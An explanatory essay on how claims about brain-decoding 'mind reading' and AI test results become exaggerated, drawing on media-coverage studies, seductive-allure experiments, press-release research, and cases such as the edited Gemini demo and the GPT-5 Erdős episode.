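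In the autumn of 2026, the press covered Brain-IT, a system from the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel that reconstructs the picture a person is looking at. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект навчився читати думки* ("Artificial intelligence has learned to read thoughts," 2026), a Ukrainian report, appears to describe the same system and draws its details from an MIT Technology Review article. The team trained the system on scans of eight people who had each viewed about 9,000 pictures. It can adapt to a new person with one hour of scanning, while earlier systems needed up to 40. It gets colors and layout right surprisingly often, but it reconstructed a cake as three sandwiches and a dog as a goat.

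As the story spread, descriptions of what the volunteers had been doing changed. According to the summary in Corky's (2026) post on an American news forum, *An AI 'Mind-Reading' Tool*, MIT Technology Review put "mind-reading" in quotation marks and limited it to "what you're looking at". Jeffay's (2026) *AI system that can 'read your mind' developed in Israel* also kept the quotation marks. InternetUA's headline dropped them and said that AI had learned to read thoughts, though the article itself said this was not literal mind reading. PCWPlus' Hungarian article *„Gondolatolvasó” AI-t dolgoztak ki kutatók, ami rekonstruálja az emlékképeinket* said the system reconstructed our memories. In Ukraine, 24 Канал's *ШІ навчився читати думки та відтворювати зображення з уяви людини* (2026) said AI reproduced images from the imagination. According to InternetUA, the researchers hope to decode fantasies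 and dreams next, so headline writers may have mistaken this plan for the result.

Each decoder so far has depended on a stock of possible answers and on time from a willing person:

| Decoder | Where its answers came from | Scanning time from the person decoded |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 2008 | The 120 test photographs | Sessions on 5 days |
| Films, 2011 | About 5,000 hours of YouTube video | About 2 hours, plus the test films |
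| Stories, 2023 | Wordings proposed by GPT-1 | 16 hours |
| Stories, 2024 | Wordings proposed by a GPT model | 70 minutes, plus 10 hours from each of two other people |
| Videos, 2025 | Words proposed by a language model | About 17 hours |
| Pictures, 2026 | An image-generating model | 1 hour, plus scans of eight other people |

The headlines leave out the set of possible answers a decoder chooses from and the hours of scanning it needs from each person. Readers who don't know about the set of answers will imagine a machine that can find any thought, and those who don't know about the hours will imagine that it works on strangers. The word "read" allows both mistakes without being false, since the decoders do read something. A headline writer who had to choose between "can tell which of 120 photographs you saw" and "can hear your thoughts" would probably choose the accurate one.

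### What the newspapers printed

In 2005, Racine, Bar-Ilan and Illes published the first study of how the press covered fMRI, based on a systematic count of articles. *Media Reporting of Neuroscience Depends on Timing, Topic and Newspaper Type* (van Atteveldt, van Aalderen-Smeets and colleagues, 2014) summarizes the findings. Coverage had grown strongly since the early 1990s, but few articles were critical and ethical issues got little space. Racine and colleagues coined the term "neuro-realism" for coverage in which a brain scan makes an experience seem real or objective, as if it had been in doubt until then. For example, a Dutch newspaper reported that scans show the brain lighting up more strongly as a lottery prize gets bigger, although it was already obvious that people prefer larger prizes.

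O'Connor, Rees and Joffe (2012) examined 2,931 articles about brain research published in six British newspapers between 2000 and 2010. Journalists presented the brain as something to look after and improve, used it to mark differences between kinds of people, and cited it as biological proof that a trait or experience was real. This last use, also known as neuro-realism, matters for mind reading because it leads readers to treat a scan as a direct view of the facts, when it is the product of a good deal of statistics.

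Van Atteveldt and colleagues had three coders rate 1,080 articles published in Dutch national dailies from 2008 to 2012. Articles earned a quarter of a point each for naming a specific technique, explaining it, stating whether the subjects were people or animals, and naming the scientific journal. Average scores were rather low. Articles from quality newspapers scored better than those from popular and free ones, but the popular papers averaged about 1.7 million readers each and the quality papers about half a million. During waves of heavy coverage, the tone became more optimistic while the level of detail stayed the same.

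They called this score accuracy, but it measures detail. An article could get a perfect score by naming fMRI, explaining it in a line, and mentioning its human volunteers and the journal, even if it announced that scientists can now read minds. Their separate rating of tone is more relevant. Articles on law, where one might expect stories about lie detection, were often skeptical or balanced, while articles on child development leaned toward optimism.

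De Jong, Kupper and colleagues (2015), in *Responsible Reporting*, read 306 Dutch newspaper articles on brain imaging from 1992 to 2012. Of these, 195 (64%) presented only the opportunities. Another 48 mentioned limits only as a disclaimer, typically a sentence saying more research was needed, and 39 (13%) balanced opportunities and limits. The articles most often described the technology as a kind of seeing, in which brain areas "light up" and a scan is a "photograph". One neuroscientist tried to correct this by telling a newspaper that a brain image is "1 percent data and 99 percent statistics", but de Jong and colleagues found no metaphor in the articles that could compete with the photograph.

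De Jong and colleagues had found in earlier interviews that Dutch neuroscientists wanted to use the popular press to dampen hype, but there was little sign of this in the newspapers. In the few articles where scientists corrected exaggerated claims, the claims were always someone else's. In seven of the 39 balanced articles, neuroscientists described the opportunities, while journalists, other academics or outside groups raised all the limits. Two neuroscientists wrote in de Volkskrant that many science fiction novels would soon have to move to the nonfiction shelves. Another, Lamme, told a regional paper that scans could predict which car a person would buy with 70% certainty. In the passage de Jong and colleagues quote, he didn't give the accuracy of random guessing, which would be 50% if the buyer was choosing between two cars.

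De Jong and colleagues concluded that neuroscientists "appear to be partly to blame". The quotations support this for the scientists who made such claims, but the study can't settle whether it is true of the profession, because printed articles don't show what editors cut from scientists' remarks. The researchers acknowledge that editors may have made such cuts, and they cite research tracing exaggeration in health news to academic press releases.

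Fewer than ten of the 306 articles dealt with mind reading, and those were more likely than the rest to carry a disclaimer. All four studies stop by 2012, before language models were used in brain decoding, and none measured what readers came to believe, though psychologists have persuaded volunteers that a sham machine was reading their thoughts. The studies do show that journalists routinely left out limitations when reporting on much less striking brain research, so the mind-reading headlines didn't require an unusual lapse in reporting.

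Academics use the phrase as well. Gilbert and Russo (2024), in *Mind-reading in AI and neurotechnology*, reviewed 1,017 academic articles and found that up to 91% suggested that brain reading makes mind reading possible, which makes it difficult to blame the phrase on journalists alone. The 91% could include articles by academics who expect mind reading in thirty years and by academics who think Kay and colleagues managed it in 2008. Whether either group is wrong depends on the definition of mind reading. On the loosest definition, telling what someone is looking at, decoders have read minds for years.

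### Where AI is a different case

People often repeat AI test results without their conditions too. Few mention the number of tries, the version or the effort setting behind a language model's score, or the 120 candidates and 13 showings behind Kay's 92%. Word choice matters in both cases, because "reading" can mean matching a scan to a photograph or knowing a person's secrets, much as "reasoning" can mean anything from answering a multiple-choice question to proving a theorem.

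The comparison is weaker on speed. On what appears to be the same 120-photograph test, *Neural encoding with unsupervised spiking convolutional neural network*, published fifteen years after the original, reported scores of 97% and 91% for the two subjects, up from 92% and 72%. The first subject's score had little room to rise, so these gains understate the progress, but even the second subject's score rose only 19 points in that time. Claude Fable gained 24 points between two successive versions on the sixteen-try measure of Kelly and colleagues. Language models improve with more text and computing power, whereas a decoder needs people to lie still for hours in a machine that costs millions. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) counted 13.5 hours from each of eight people as a large amount of data per person.

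A headline about mind reading stays wrong for much longer than a typical exaggeration about AI. Someone who read the Fox News headline in 2008 and decided that scanners could not read an unwilling stranger's thoughts was right then and is still right in December 2026, while a person who dismissed a claim about AI and mathematics in 2024 may have been right for only a year or two. Distrusting headlines has been a good policy for brain scanning, but in AI it can easily lead people to underestimate what the technology can do. Readers can at least try a chatbot themselves, but almost nobody can check a claim about a brain decoder.

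Some limits on brain decoding have turned out to be temporary. According to the NIH summary from May 2023, a decoder trained on one person could not work on another. Tang and Huth had moved decoders between people by the following year, and Wang (2025) has since pooled recordings from 159 people in four languages, so a reader who still relies on the 2023 summary underestimates the technology. The requirement for cooperation has lasted longer, since Tang and Huth still needed more than an hour of scans from a person who had agreed to provide them. *Mental state decoders* (2024), an opinion paper, argues on logical and ethical grounds that fMRI decoders "are not, and likely cannot be," useful for real-world decisions. Better scores on willing volunteers don't answer that objection, since a court would want to know about an unwilling suspect.

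## Does irrelevant scientific detail make a claim more convincing?

The study that counted newspaper articles about brain scans did not measure what readers came to believe. Psychologists have tested a narrower question, which is whether people rate an explanation more highly when it includes a fact about the brain that explains nothing. People usually do, by a modest amount, and psychologists call this the seductive allure effect. It is much less certain that the added fact makes people believe something they would otherwise have doubted.

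### A sentence about the frontal lobe

Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) wrote short descriptions of 18 findings from psychology, with four explanations of each. One finding, the "curse of knowledge", is that people who know a fact, such as the capital of Connecticut, overestimate how many others know it. They might guess 80% when the true figure is 50%. Two of the four explanations gave a reason for this, and the other two only restated it. The table paraphrases the slightly edited version in Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*.

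| | Gives a reason | Restates the finding |
|---|---|---|
| No neuroscience | People struggle to see things as a less informed person would, so they assume others know what they know. | People are worse at judging what others know than at judging what they know themselves. |
| Neuroscience added | The same, plus a sentence tracing the "curse" to frontal lobe circuits that play a part in self-knowledge. | The same, plus the identical sentence about the frontal lobe. |

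The frontal lobe sentence only gives the error's location. All thinking happens somewhere in the brain, so the location doesn't explain why people guess too high rather than too low. Neuroscientists confirmed that the added material explained nothing.

The raters were 81 novices, 22 students taking a course in cognitive neuroscience, and 48 neuroscience experts, who scored the explanations from −3 to +3. All three groups rated the real reasons above the restatements. The added neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of the restatements but not the experts'. It also lowered the experts' ratings of the real reasons. The students were, if anything, more susceptible than the novices, so taking a single course did not make them less susceptible.

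With 22 students, that last comparison is shaky, and the groups probably differed in more than their knowledge of neuroscience. Discover's *Critiquing a Classic* makes this point and adds that the neuroscience raised ratings by about one point on the seven-point scale. Every average fell between −1 and +1, so the extra sentence made poor explanations look mediocre rather than excellent.

### Length, jargon and the brain

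In the 2008 experiment, the explanations with neuroscience were also longer, and people tend to prefer longer explanations even when the extra words add nothing. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) instead padded some explanations with superfluous social psychology, and ratings did not rise. That seems to rule out length as the cause, but the padding may have struck readers as off topic and lowered ratings as much as the extra length raised them.

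Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, avoided the problem by using a long and a short version of each kind of explanation. They lengthened the plain explanations with empty psychological wording and trimmed the ones with neuroscience. More than 300 people, some students and others paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, rated explanations of four of the original findings.

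| Comparison | Average ratings | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Real reason against restatement | 0.58 and −0.13 | 0.71 |
| With neuroscience against without | 0.34 and 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Long against short | 0.34 and 0.12 | 0.22 |

The objection about length was partly right, because extra words raised ratings about as much as neuroscience did. The two effects were independent, so some of the effect found for neuroscience in the 2008 comparison was probably due to length. Each effect was about a third as large as the effect of giving a real reason.

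Weisberg and colleagues also had about 260 people compare two explanations, one that gave a real reason and one that only restated what it was meant to explain. People could choose either one or call them equal. They picked the real reason 64% of the time when neither explanation mentioned the brain, 72% when both did, and 52% when only the restatement did. Even 52% is well above the 33% that random choice would give. Most of the drop from 64% to 52% came from the undergraduates, and the online workers showed almost no drop.

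The participants also had to justify their choices. When the options included neuroscience, 58% of the justifications mentioned it, and 84% of those mentioned it as a strength of the explanation. One participant wrote that an explanation "seems more factual because it is talking about brain parts and stuff". A skeptic complained of "mumbo jumbo about the frontal lobes".

Explanations with technical terms such as "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe" scored no higher than versions with plain phrases such as "brain scans", and both scored higher than explanations that left the brain out. The layout of the text may matter more than technical vocabulary. For one of the four findings, the neuroscience was in a separate sentence and had little or no effect, and many participants remarked that it had nothing to do with the question.

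### Pictures of brains

Many people confuse this research with a separate set of experiments on pictures. McCabe and Castel (2008), in *Seeing is believing*, gave 156 undergraduates three invented news articles with faulty reasoning. One concluded that watching television improves mathematical ability because television and arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe. Each article came with a brain image, a bar graph or no picture, and the students rated on a four-point scale whether its scientific reasoning made sense. Ratings were highest with the brain image, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings vary between people). Articles with a bar graph were rated no higher than those with no picture.

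In a second experiment, the brain image had a larger effect than an equally colorful map of brain activity that did not look like a brain, but the difference was only 0.20 standard deviations. In a third, 108 students read a real BBC article about detecting lies with brain scans. Those who saw a brain image agreed more that scans could serve as lie detectors, and this effect was the largest, at 0.40 standard deviations.

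Critics objected that the brain image gave more information than the bar graph. The graph showed one total for the whole temporal lobe, while the image also showed the location and shape of the activity. Two similar patches in the same spot are better evidence that television and arithmetic have something in common than two similar totals are, so some of the students may have been reasoning sensibly.

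That objection doesn't apply to the lie detector experiment, which compared a picture with no picture. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, repeated it ten times with 1,971 people, including students, schoolchildren, members of the public and online workers. The effect ranged from −0.06 to 0.32 points on the four-point scale, and only one of the ten results, from a sample of 68, was statistically significant. Combined with the original data, the estimate was 0.07 points, with a margin of error from 0.00 to 0.14. An increase of 0.07 is equivalent to seven readers in a hundred moving up one point and the rest not moving.

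One possible explanation was that the public had learned to distrust neuroscience since 2008. To test this, Michael and colleagues repeated the experiment on neuroscience text five times, with about 800 people. When these results were combined with the 2008 result, added neuroscience raised the ratings of restatements by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, with an uncertainty range of 0.23 to 0.57, so the text still influenced people. The picture may instead have added little because the BBC article already discussed brain scans at length. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues also found that neuroscience text raised ratings and that an fMRI picture beside it raised them no further.

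Academics who worried that brain images impressed the public too easily had meanwhile read too much into the original result, which came from 108 students. Michael and colleagues quote two writers in an education journal who stated that brain images make educators and scientists more likely to believe what they read. McCabe and Castel had tested only undergraduates and described their own effects as small to medium.

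### The appeal of smaller parts

Two explanations remain for the effect of neuroscience text. People may be fascinated by the brain in particular, or they may like any explanation that refers to the parts a thing is made of. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor tested this in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, using findings from six sciences. They ranked the sciences from social science down through psychology, neuroscience, biology, chemistry and physics, so that each could in principle explain the one above it. They then combined an explanation from one science with irrelevant information from the science just below it.

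One of the biology findings is that male anole lizards bob their heads to attract females but also do it when another male is near. The real explanation was that the males are territorial and the bobbing is a threat. The empty one was that the males are looking for mates and that head-bobbing is common in the mating season. Hopkins and colleagues could add to either one that aggression goes along with high testosterone. They kept the four versions of each explanation within four words of each other, which removes the earlier objection about length.

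Across all six sciences, 259 people rated explanations 1.26 on average with the lower-level detail and 1.04 without it. The difference of 0.22 is nearly the same as the gap for neuroscience in the 2015 experiment. The detail raised ratings most in psychology, the only science in which the increase was statistically clear on its own. Ratings rose less in physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience. In social science, the added psychology lowered ratings from 1.13 to 0.90.

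This exception counts against a general preference for smaller parts, because societies are made of individual people and such a preference should have raised those ratings too. The participants' opinions of the sciences probably explain it. They rated psychology below all the natural sciences for rigor, difficulty and prestige, and neuroscience above all of them, even physics. Adding neuroscience to psychology therefore brings in a more respected field as well as a lower level of explanation, while adding psychology to social science brings in only the lower level, from a field that many people don't regard as very scientific.

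It is often reasonable to look for an explanation one level down, as when hormones help to explain aggression. Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018), in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, asked 82 people which methods would help scientists to explain various findings, without giving them any explanations to rate. Participants mostly chose methods from the same science or the one just below it, rather than always choosing the most basic science. The seductive allure effect may come from applying this reasonable habit to a detail that explains nothing. But a preference for lower-level detail can't fully explain the effect, since Eriksson (2012) found that meaningless mathematics raised people's ratings of research abstracts in biology and social science, and an equation is not lower-level detail.

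### Satisfying or convincing

Väth and colleagues compare their results with a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) by Bennett and McLaughlin (2023), which combined 60 experiments on laypeople from 28 publications. Adding neuroscience raised ratings by an average of 0.25 standard deviations. This means that a randomly chosen person who saw the neuroscience would give a higher rating than one who did not about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. Results varied considerably across the experiments, so a new one could plausibly find anything from a small negative effect to a large positive one.

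| Experiments included | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| All 60 | 0.25 |
| Without eight outliers | 0.20 |
| Each person rated material with and without neuroscience | 0.28 |
| Each person saw only one version | 0.18 |
| One version each, rated for satisfaction, quality or felt understanding | 0.28 |
| One version each, rated for agreement or convincingness | 0.09 |

The last four rows also leave out the outliers. Bennett and McLaughlin found larger effects for text than for pictures, consistent with the replications. They also found fewer small studies with no effect than expected, which usually means that some went unpublished. Only one of the four unpublished studies they traced had a statistically significant result, so the true average may be somewhat lower.

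Irrelevant neuroscience seems to make people more satisfied with an explanation (0.28) without making them agree with it much more (0.09), and this difference bears most directly on inflated beliefs. But 11 of the 18 experiments on agreement are the lie detector experiment and its ten replications, all of which tested a brain image. The 0.09 therefore mostly reflects the effect of brain images, and is weak evidence about how much neuroscience text can change beliefs.

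An experiment by Rhodes, Rodriguez and Shah (2014) separates satisfaction from belief more cleanly because it used text. Participants read a mock news article about a psychology study, with or without irrelevant neuroscience. Those who got the neuroscience felt they understood the study much better, by 0.94 standard deviations. They did not find the article more convincing, and they were no better at spotting a flaw in the study it described. These readers could be hard to correct, since people who feel they understand something have little reason to look it up.

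Most of the other experiments could not have detected a change in belief about the facts. Hopkins and colleagues, for example, told participants that every finding came from solid, replicable research and that only the explanations varied in quality, so participants did not have to judge whether, for instance, lizards really bob their heads at rivals. For a newspaper reader, the finding itself is in doubt.

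Väth and colleagues supply the best evidence on who is susceptible. They registered their plan in advance, recruited people online in German and English, and analyzed 1,624 ratings from 430 participants, well short of the 1,000 they had hoped for. Each participant rated up to four explanations, one of each type, and reported their education on a scale from 0 (no high school diploma) to 5 (a postdoctoral researcher, lecturer or professor in neuroscience or a related field). A real reason doubled the odds of a higher rating, compared with a restatement. The effect of added neuroscience depended on education, and their statistical model implies the following multiplier:

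odds multiplier = e^(0.326 − 0.446 × (level − 2.22) ÷ 1.45)

The sample's average education level was 2.22, with a standard deviation of 1.45. A multiplier of 1 means that the neuroscience made no difference.

| Education level | Participants | Effect of added neuroscience on the odds of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no high school diploma | 37 | × 2.7 |
| 1: high school diploma | 124 | × 2.0 |
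| 2: general university degree | 112 | × 1.5 |
| 3: degree in natural sciences | 73 | × 1.1 |
| 4: PhD in neuroscience or a related field | 33 | × 0.8 |
| 5: postdoc, lecturer or professor in such a field | 51 | × 0.6 |

For people with a high school diploma, an empty sentence about the brain made an explanation more convincing by as much as a real reason did. It had almost no effect on people with a natural science degree, and it made the explanation less convincing to academics in the field. The model treats the effect as changing steadily from one education level to the next, so the estimates for individual levels are less certain than the overall trend. Väth and colleagues also moved the neuroscience into a separate sentence, which seemed to make it easier to dismiss in the 2015 experiments, so their estimates may be low.

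Two of their results differ from the 2008 results. The neuroscience made real reasons and restatements more convincing by about the same amount, and the experts were no better than anyone else at telling real reasons from restatements. Some academics gave restatements two or three points out of three. The experts' training seems to have taught them to discount irrelevant mentions of the brain without making them better at recognizing empty explanations.

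Ratings also differed about as much between the 18 findings as between real reasons and restatements, so an experiment with a single example is risky. One of the researchers has used the curse-of-knowledge example in lectures since 2008. The 887 students whose ratings they analyzed liked the real reason without neuroscience best, but that pattern became stable only after about 400 students had taken part.

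### Technical terms about AI

These experiments added neuroscience, chemistry or mathematics to explanations, so their results apply to AI by analogy. The analogy is fairly close for phrases such as "neural network" or "hundreds of billions of parameters" (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Like testosterone in the lizard example, these phrases refer to small parts underlying behavior, and they rarely help a buyer judge whether the system will get a tax question right. If the analogy holds, they should make people feel that they understand a product, but have less effect on how often people expect it to succeed.

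The analogy is weaker where technical detail affects performance. A chatbot that searches the web before answering is more likely to have recent facts, so a reader who gives weight to that detail isn't making a mistake. The psychologists could ask specialists to confirm that a sentence about the frontal lobe added nothing to an explanation, but AI specialists would often disagree about whether a sentence describing an AI product was similarly empty. Public attitudes also differ. Participants in these experiments held neuroscience in higher regard than physics, whereas 83% of the public respondents in Loakman and Lin's survey thought that AI was having a negative effect on society. Some readers might rate an explanation lower because it contains the word "AI".

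### Machines that pretended to read minds

*Empirical neuroenchantment* (Ali, Lifshitz and Raz, 2014) used a fake brain scanner, whereas participants in the other experiments read about science. The researchers built the scanner from 1960s medical scrap and the dome of an old salon hair dryer, and 58 students came to their laboratory at McGill University in Montreal for a study of "The Neural Correlates of Thought". Each student thought of a two-digit number, a three-digit number, a color and a country, wrote them down, and hid the paper in a pocket. An experimenter taped useless electrodes to the student's face, and a video of rotating brain slices played with scanner noises. The computer then displayed all four answers, which the experimenter had obtained with a magician's trick.

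Afterward, 76% of the students rated the machine's believability at 4 or more on a scale from 0 to 6. The participants included 26 students from Raz's own advanced course on brain imaging. Raz, a former magician, had told them repeatedly that mind reading was impossible, tested them on it in the final exam, and performed mind-reading tricks in class. About 65% of them believed in the machine anyway, which implies that about 84% of the others did, so knowledge helped only a little.

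The students had better grounds for belief than the readers of an article with an irrelevant sentence about the frontal lobe, because they had watched the machine succeed. Someone guessing the two numbers at random would get both right about once in 81,000 tries, so the students were right to conclude that the machine, or somebody, had their answers, but they were wrong about how. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to scientists in a university laboratory may be reasonable, and that their design can't separate the influence of brain scanning from that of the laboratory and its experts. A group that saw the same trick without a scanner would have helped separate them.

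After the machine revealed the numbers, the color and the country, both groups of students also thought it more likely than before that it could decode more complex thoughts. Extrapolating from a success is sensible when the success is real, but working brain decoders have needed hours of scanning and a limited set of possible answers.

In *Emulating future neurotechnology using magic*, Olson, Cyr and colleagues (2023) convinced 59 participants that a sham brain-reading device could tell what they liked, notice when they had made a mistake and uncover attitudes they held deep down. It then gave each of them a randomly assigned verdict that their brain was favorable or unfavorable toward charity. About 80% of the participants offered reasons why the verdict made sense, and their stated attitudes toward charity moved in its direction, but the amounts they donated did not change.

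## How does a test result become an exaggerated claim about AI?

In the experiments with sham brain scanners, the researchers invented the false claim, but exaggerated claims about AI more often begin with a real test. Someone runs a system on a set of tasks and writes up the result, a company or university announces it, a journalist turns the announcement into a story, and a reader remembers one sentence of it. Each person has to shorten the account, and the conditions of the test are usually left out first. The counts of brain-scan articles covered only what the newspapers printed, so they could not show who had left out the conditions. In health science, researchers have compared the news with both the press release and the original paper.

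### Press releases about health

Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, and 668 news stories that followed, with the original papers. They checked whether the releases and stories gave readers more direct advice than the paper did, turned a correlation into a cause ("drinking wine increases cancer risk"), or applied a result from animals or cells to people. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with 348 releases that the same universities issued in 2014 and 2015.

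| Year and type of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, if the release had it | News stories with it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| 2011, cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| 2011, animals to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| 2014–15, advice | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| 2014–15, cause | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| 2014–15, animals to people | 21% | 72% | 9% |

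At the 2011 rates, about seven in ten news stories that exaggerated a causal claim followed a press release that had already exaggerated it. Journalists added some exaggeration but repeated more from the releases. Sumner and colleagues point out that scientists approve most of these releases, so press officers aren't solely to blame either.

People usually summarize the 2011 result on causes as an odds ratio of 20, which is itself easy to exaggerate. The odds are the share of stories that overstate divided by the share that don't: 0.81 ÷ 0.19 = 4.3 after an overstated release, and 0.18 ÷ 0.82 = 0.22 after a careful one. The ratio of these odds is about 20, but a headline saying that overstated releases make exaggerated news "20 times more likely" would be wrong, since 81% is only four and a half times 18%.

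The result for advice disappeared in the second study, probably because advice was poorly measured. If a paper linked chocolate to lower disease risk and a journalist added that readers shouldn't overindulge, the coders had to count the warning as exaggeration. A milder problem with the measure of causal claims is that it counts a change from "linked to" to "might increase" as a stronger claim. Bratton and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers did not consistently tell such wordings apart, so some of the exaggeration in the table would not have changed what anyone believed.

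### Whether caution costs coverage

Press officers may exaggerate because they expect more coverage. In 2011, exaggerated releases made the news 7 percentage points more often than careful ones for all three types of exaggeration, and in 2014–15 the differences were 12, 1 and 9 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, and both teams reported no evidence that exaggeration attracts coverage. But exaggerated releases made the news more often in all six comparisons, and a Dutch study of 129 releases, which Bratton and colleagues describe, found them 1.5 times as likely to do so. Exaggeration seems more likely to bring a little extra coverage than none, though exciting findings may attract both exaggeration and journalists.

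The evidence on caveats is more encouraging. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial in which nine British press offices submitted drafts of 312 releases before issuing them. The researchers randomly assigned each draft to receive a suggested headline and main claim that matched the evidence, an explicit sentence on whether the study could show a cause, both, or only a trivial change, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices were free to refuse the changes. The team then collected 2,257 news items and compared them with the releases.

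Releases for which the researchers had suggested a caveat made the news 53% of the time, against 56% for the others, a difference well within chance. Suggesting a better-matched headline and claim made no difference (55% in both groups). When Adams and colleagues sorted the releases by what they finally contained, 66% of those with a caveat made the news, against 52% of those without. Sumner and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 2011, at 69% against 51%, and suspected that press offices add caveats mainly to stories they already expect to do well.

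Caveats had no visible downside in the trial, but it could have missed a modest one. Many press offices had become more cautious before the researchers suggested anything, and others turned the suggestions down. Of the releases in the caveat groups, 40% contained a statement about cause and effect, compared with 17% of the rest, which left little contrast to test.

In the same trial, 20% of news items included such a statement when the press release did, compared with fewer than 1% when it did not. Caution in the main claim carried over more often: 67% of news items matched their opening claim to the evidence when the release had, compared with 39% when it had not. Both comparisons are based on what the releases contained, not on the random assignment, so they show an association. Even so, the first sentence of a release is probably the best place for a press officer to be careful.

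### Sensational words in AI papers

Nobody appears to have traced AI claims from paper to newspaper in this way. It would be harder because AI companies often publish test results only in their own announcements, so there is no peer-reviewed paper to compare against. Researchers have instead studied each step separately, starting with the paper's abstract.

Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, counted sensational words in abstracts from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. These included words that stress how important, new, rigorous or large-scale the work is. The rate rose from 1.10 per 100 words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, or from about two to about three in a 200-word abstract. It also rose outside machine learning, but more slowly.

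A word count can't establish exaggeration, because some results are new or large-scale, and machine learning produced many of those between 2015 and 2024. Rangarajan and Krishnan suspect that AI writing assistants have made the problem worse, because the gap in word use between machine learning and other fields widened after late 2022, but their only evidence is the timing. Promotional language was also increasing before chatbots. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) describes an earlier analysis of about 2.4 million abstracts from NIH-funded biomedical research, in which promotional adjectives became significantly more common between 1985 and 2020.

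### What announcements leave out

A company announcing a model chooses which tests to report. *SLR-Eval* (2026) lists the 26 public coding benchmarks that six developers reported in 39 model releases between October 2025 and October 2026. Of these, 24 specify in advance what the program has to do, and no benchmark's documentation describes tasks that require judging whether the requested behavior is sound, which working programmers often have to do. Someone who takes a coding score of 90% to mean that the model can do 90% of a programmer's job has an inflated belief, even though the score is correct.

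Developers can also choose which model takes each test. In an interview quoted in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said that the results for Llama 4, the model family Meta released in 2025, "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. If so, no single model had achieved all the scores. The paper also criticizes OpenAI's launch of its o3 model in late 2024, which featured results on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. OpenAI had funded the benchmark, kept the partnership secret until the launch, and agreed only verbally not to train the model on it. This doesn't show that o3's score was too high, but outsiders had no good way to rule that out.

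These cases may not be typical. If developers trained for the tests they report, or published only flattering results, their models should look stronger on those tests than on others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared ability estimates from nine benchmarks that leading developers had reported with estimates from ten that they had not. It found no statistically significant sign of this pattern, though with 19 benchmarks it could easily have missed a small effect. The conclusion of a flawed comparison can also be true. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* finds a mistake in Anthropic's comparison of Claude 3 with GPT-4, but its writer, who had used both, agreed that Claude 3 was slightly better.

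### The Gemini video

Google's demonstration of its Gemini model in December 2023 involved more than a favorable choice of test. The video appeared to show a person chatting aloud with a model that was watching through a camera. Google confirmed to the BBC that its staff had in fact made it "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* sets out the differences scene by scene:

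| Scene | What viewers saw | What Google's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Rubber duck | A person squeezes the duck and mentions the squeak, and Gemini works out what it is | Showed a still image, then typed that the duck squeaks when squeezed |
| Cups and ball | Gemini follows a ball hidden under moving cups | Told the model where the ball was and showed images representing the swaps |
| World map | Asked for a game idea, Gemini invents "guess the country" | Typed the rules of the game and gave examples of a right and a wrong answer |

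Gemini did produce the answers, but the video left out the help it had received. In the map scene, Gemini appeared to invent a game when the prompt had given it the rules, and inventing a game is much harder than playing one whose rules are supplied. A footnote said that "latency has been reduced and Gemini outputs have been shortened for brevity", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged*. Viewers who read it would have known that Gemini responded more slowly in reality, but not that the conversation in the video never took place.

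When Google released the video, it also published the prompts behind it in *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a December 6 post on its developer blog. In one example, Chen showed Gemini three photographs of a hand, asked what he was doing, and added the hint that it was a game. Gemini answered rock, paper, scissors. The video had 1.6 million views, but few viewers are likely to have read the post, and the discrepancy between the video and the prompts became news only after Bloomberg Opinion reported it. Fortune (2023) reported that on December 11 Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, told a conference the video was "completely real" because the prompts and responses were real. That was a fair defense of the answers, but not of the impression the video gave that the model was listening and watching.

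### Ten problems that were already solved

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks the hundreds of problems left behind by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. On the site, "open" means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. In October 2025, Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten problems that were "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". This small change in wording turned a true statement into a false one, because GPT-5 had found already published papers that solved the problems.

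Bloom objected almost immediately. Fortune (2025) and eWeek quote him as calling Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", while The Decoder has the milder "misinterpretation", so the correction also changed as it was reported. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. By October 22, a few days after posting, Weil had deleted the claim. Few claims about AI are corrected so quickly and authoritatively. This one was because it concerned ten specific problems on a public list whose owner was paying attention, whereas nobody maintains a similar list for a claim that AI is transforming medicine.

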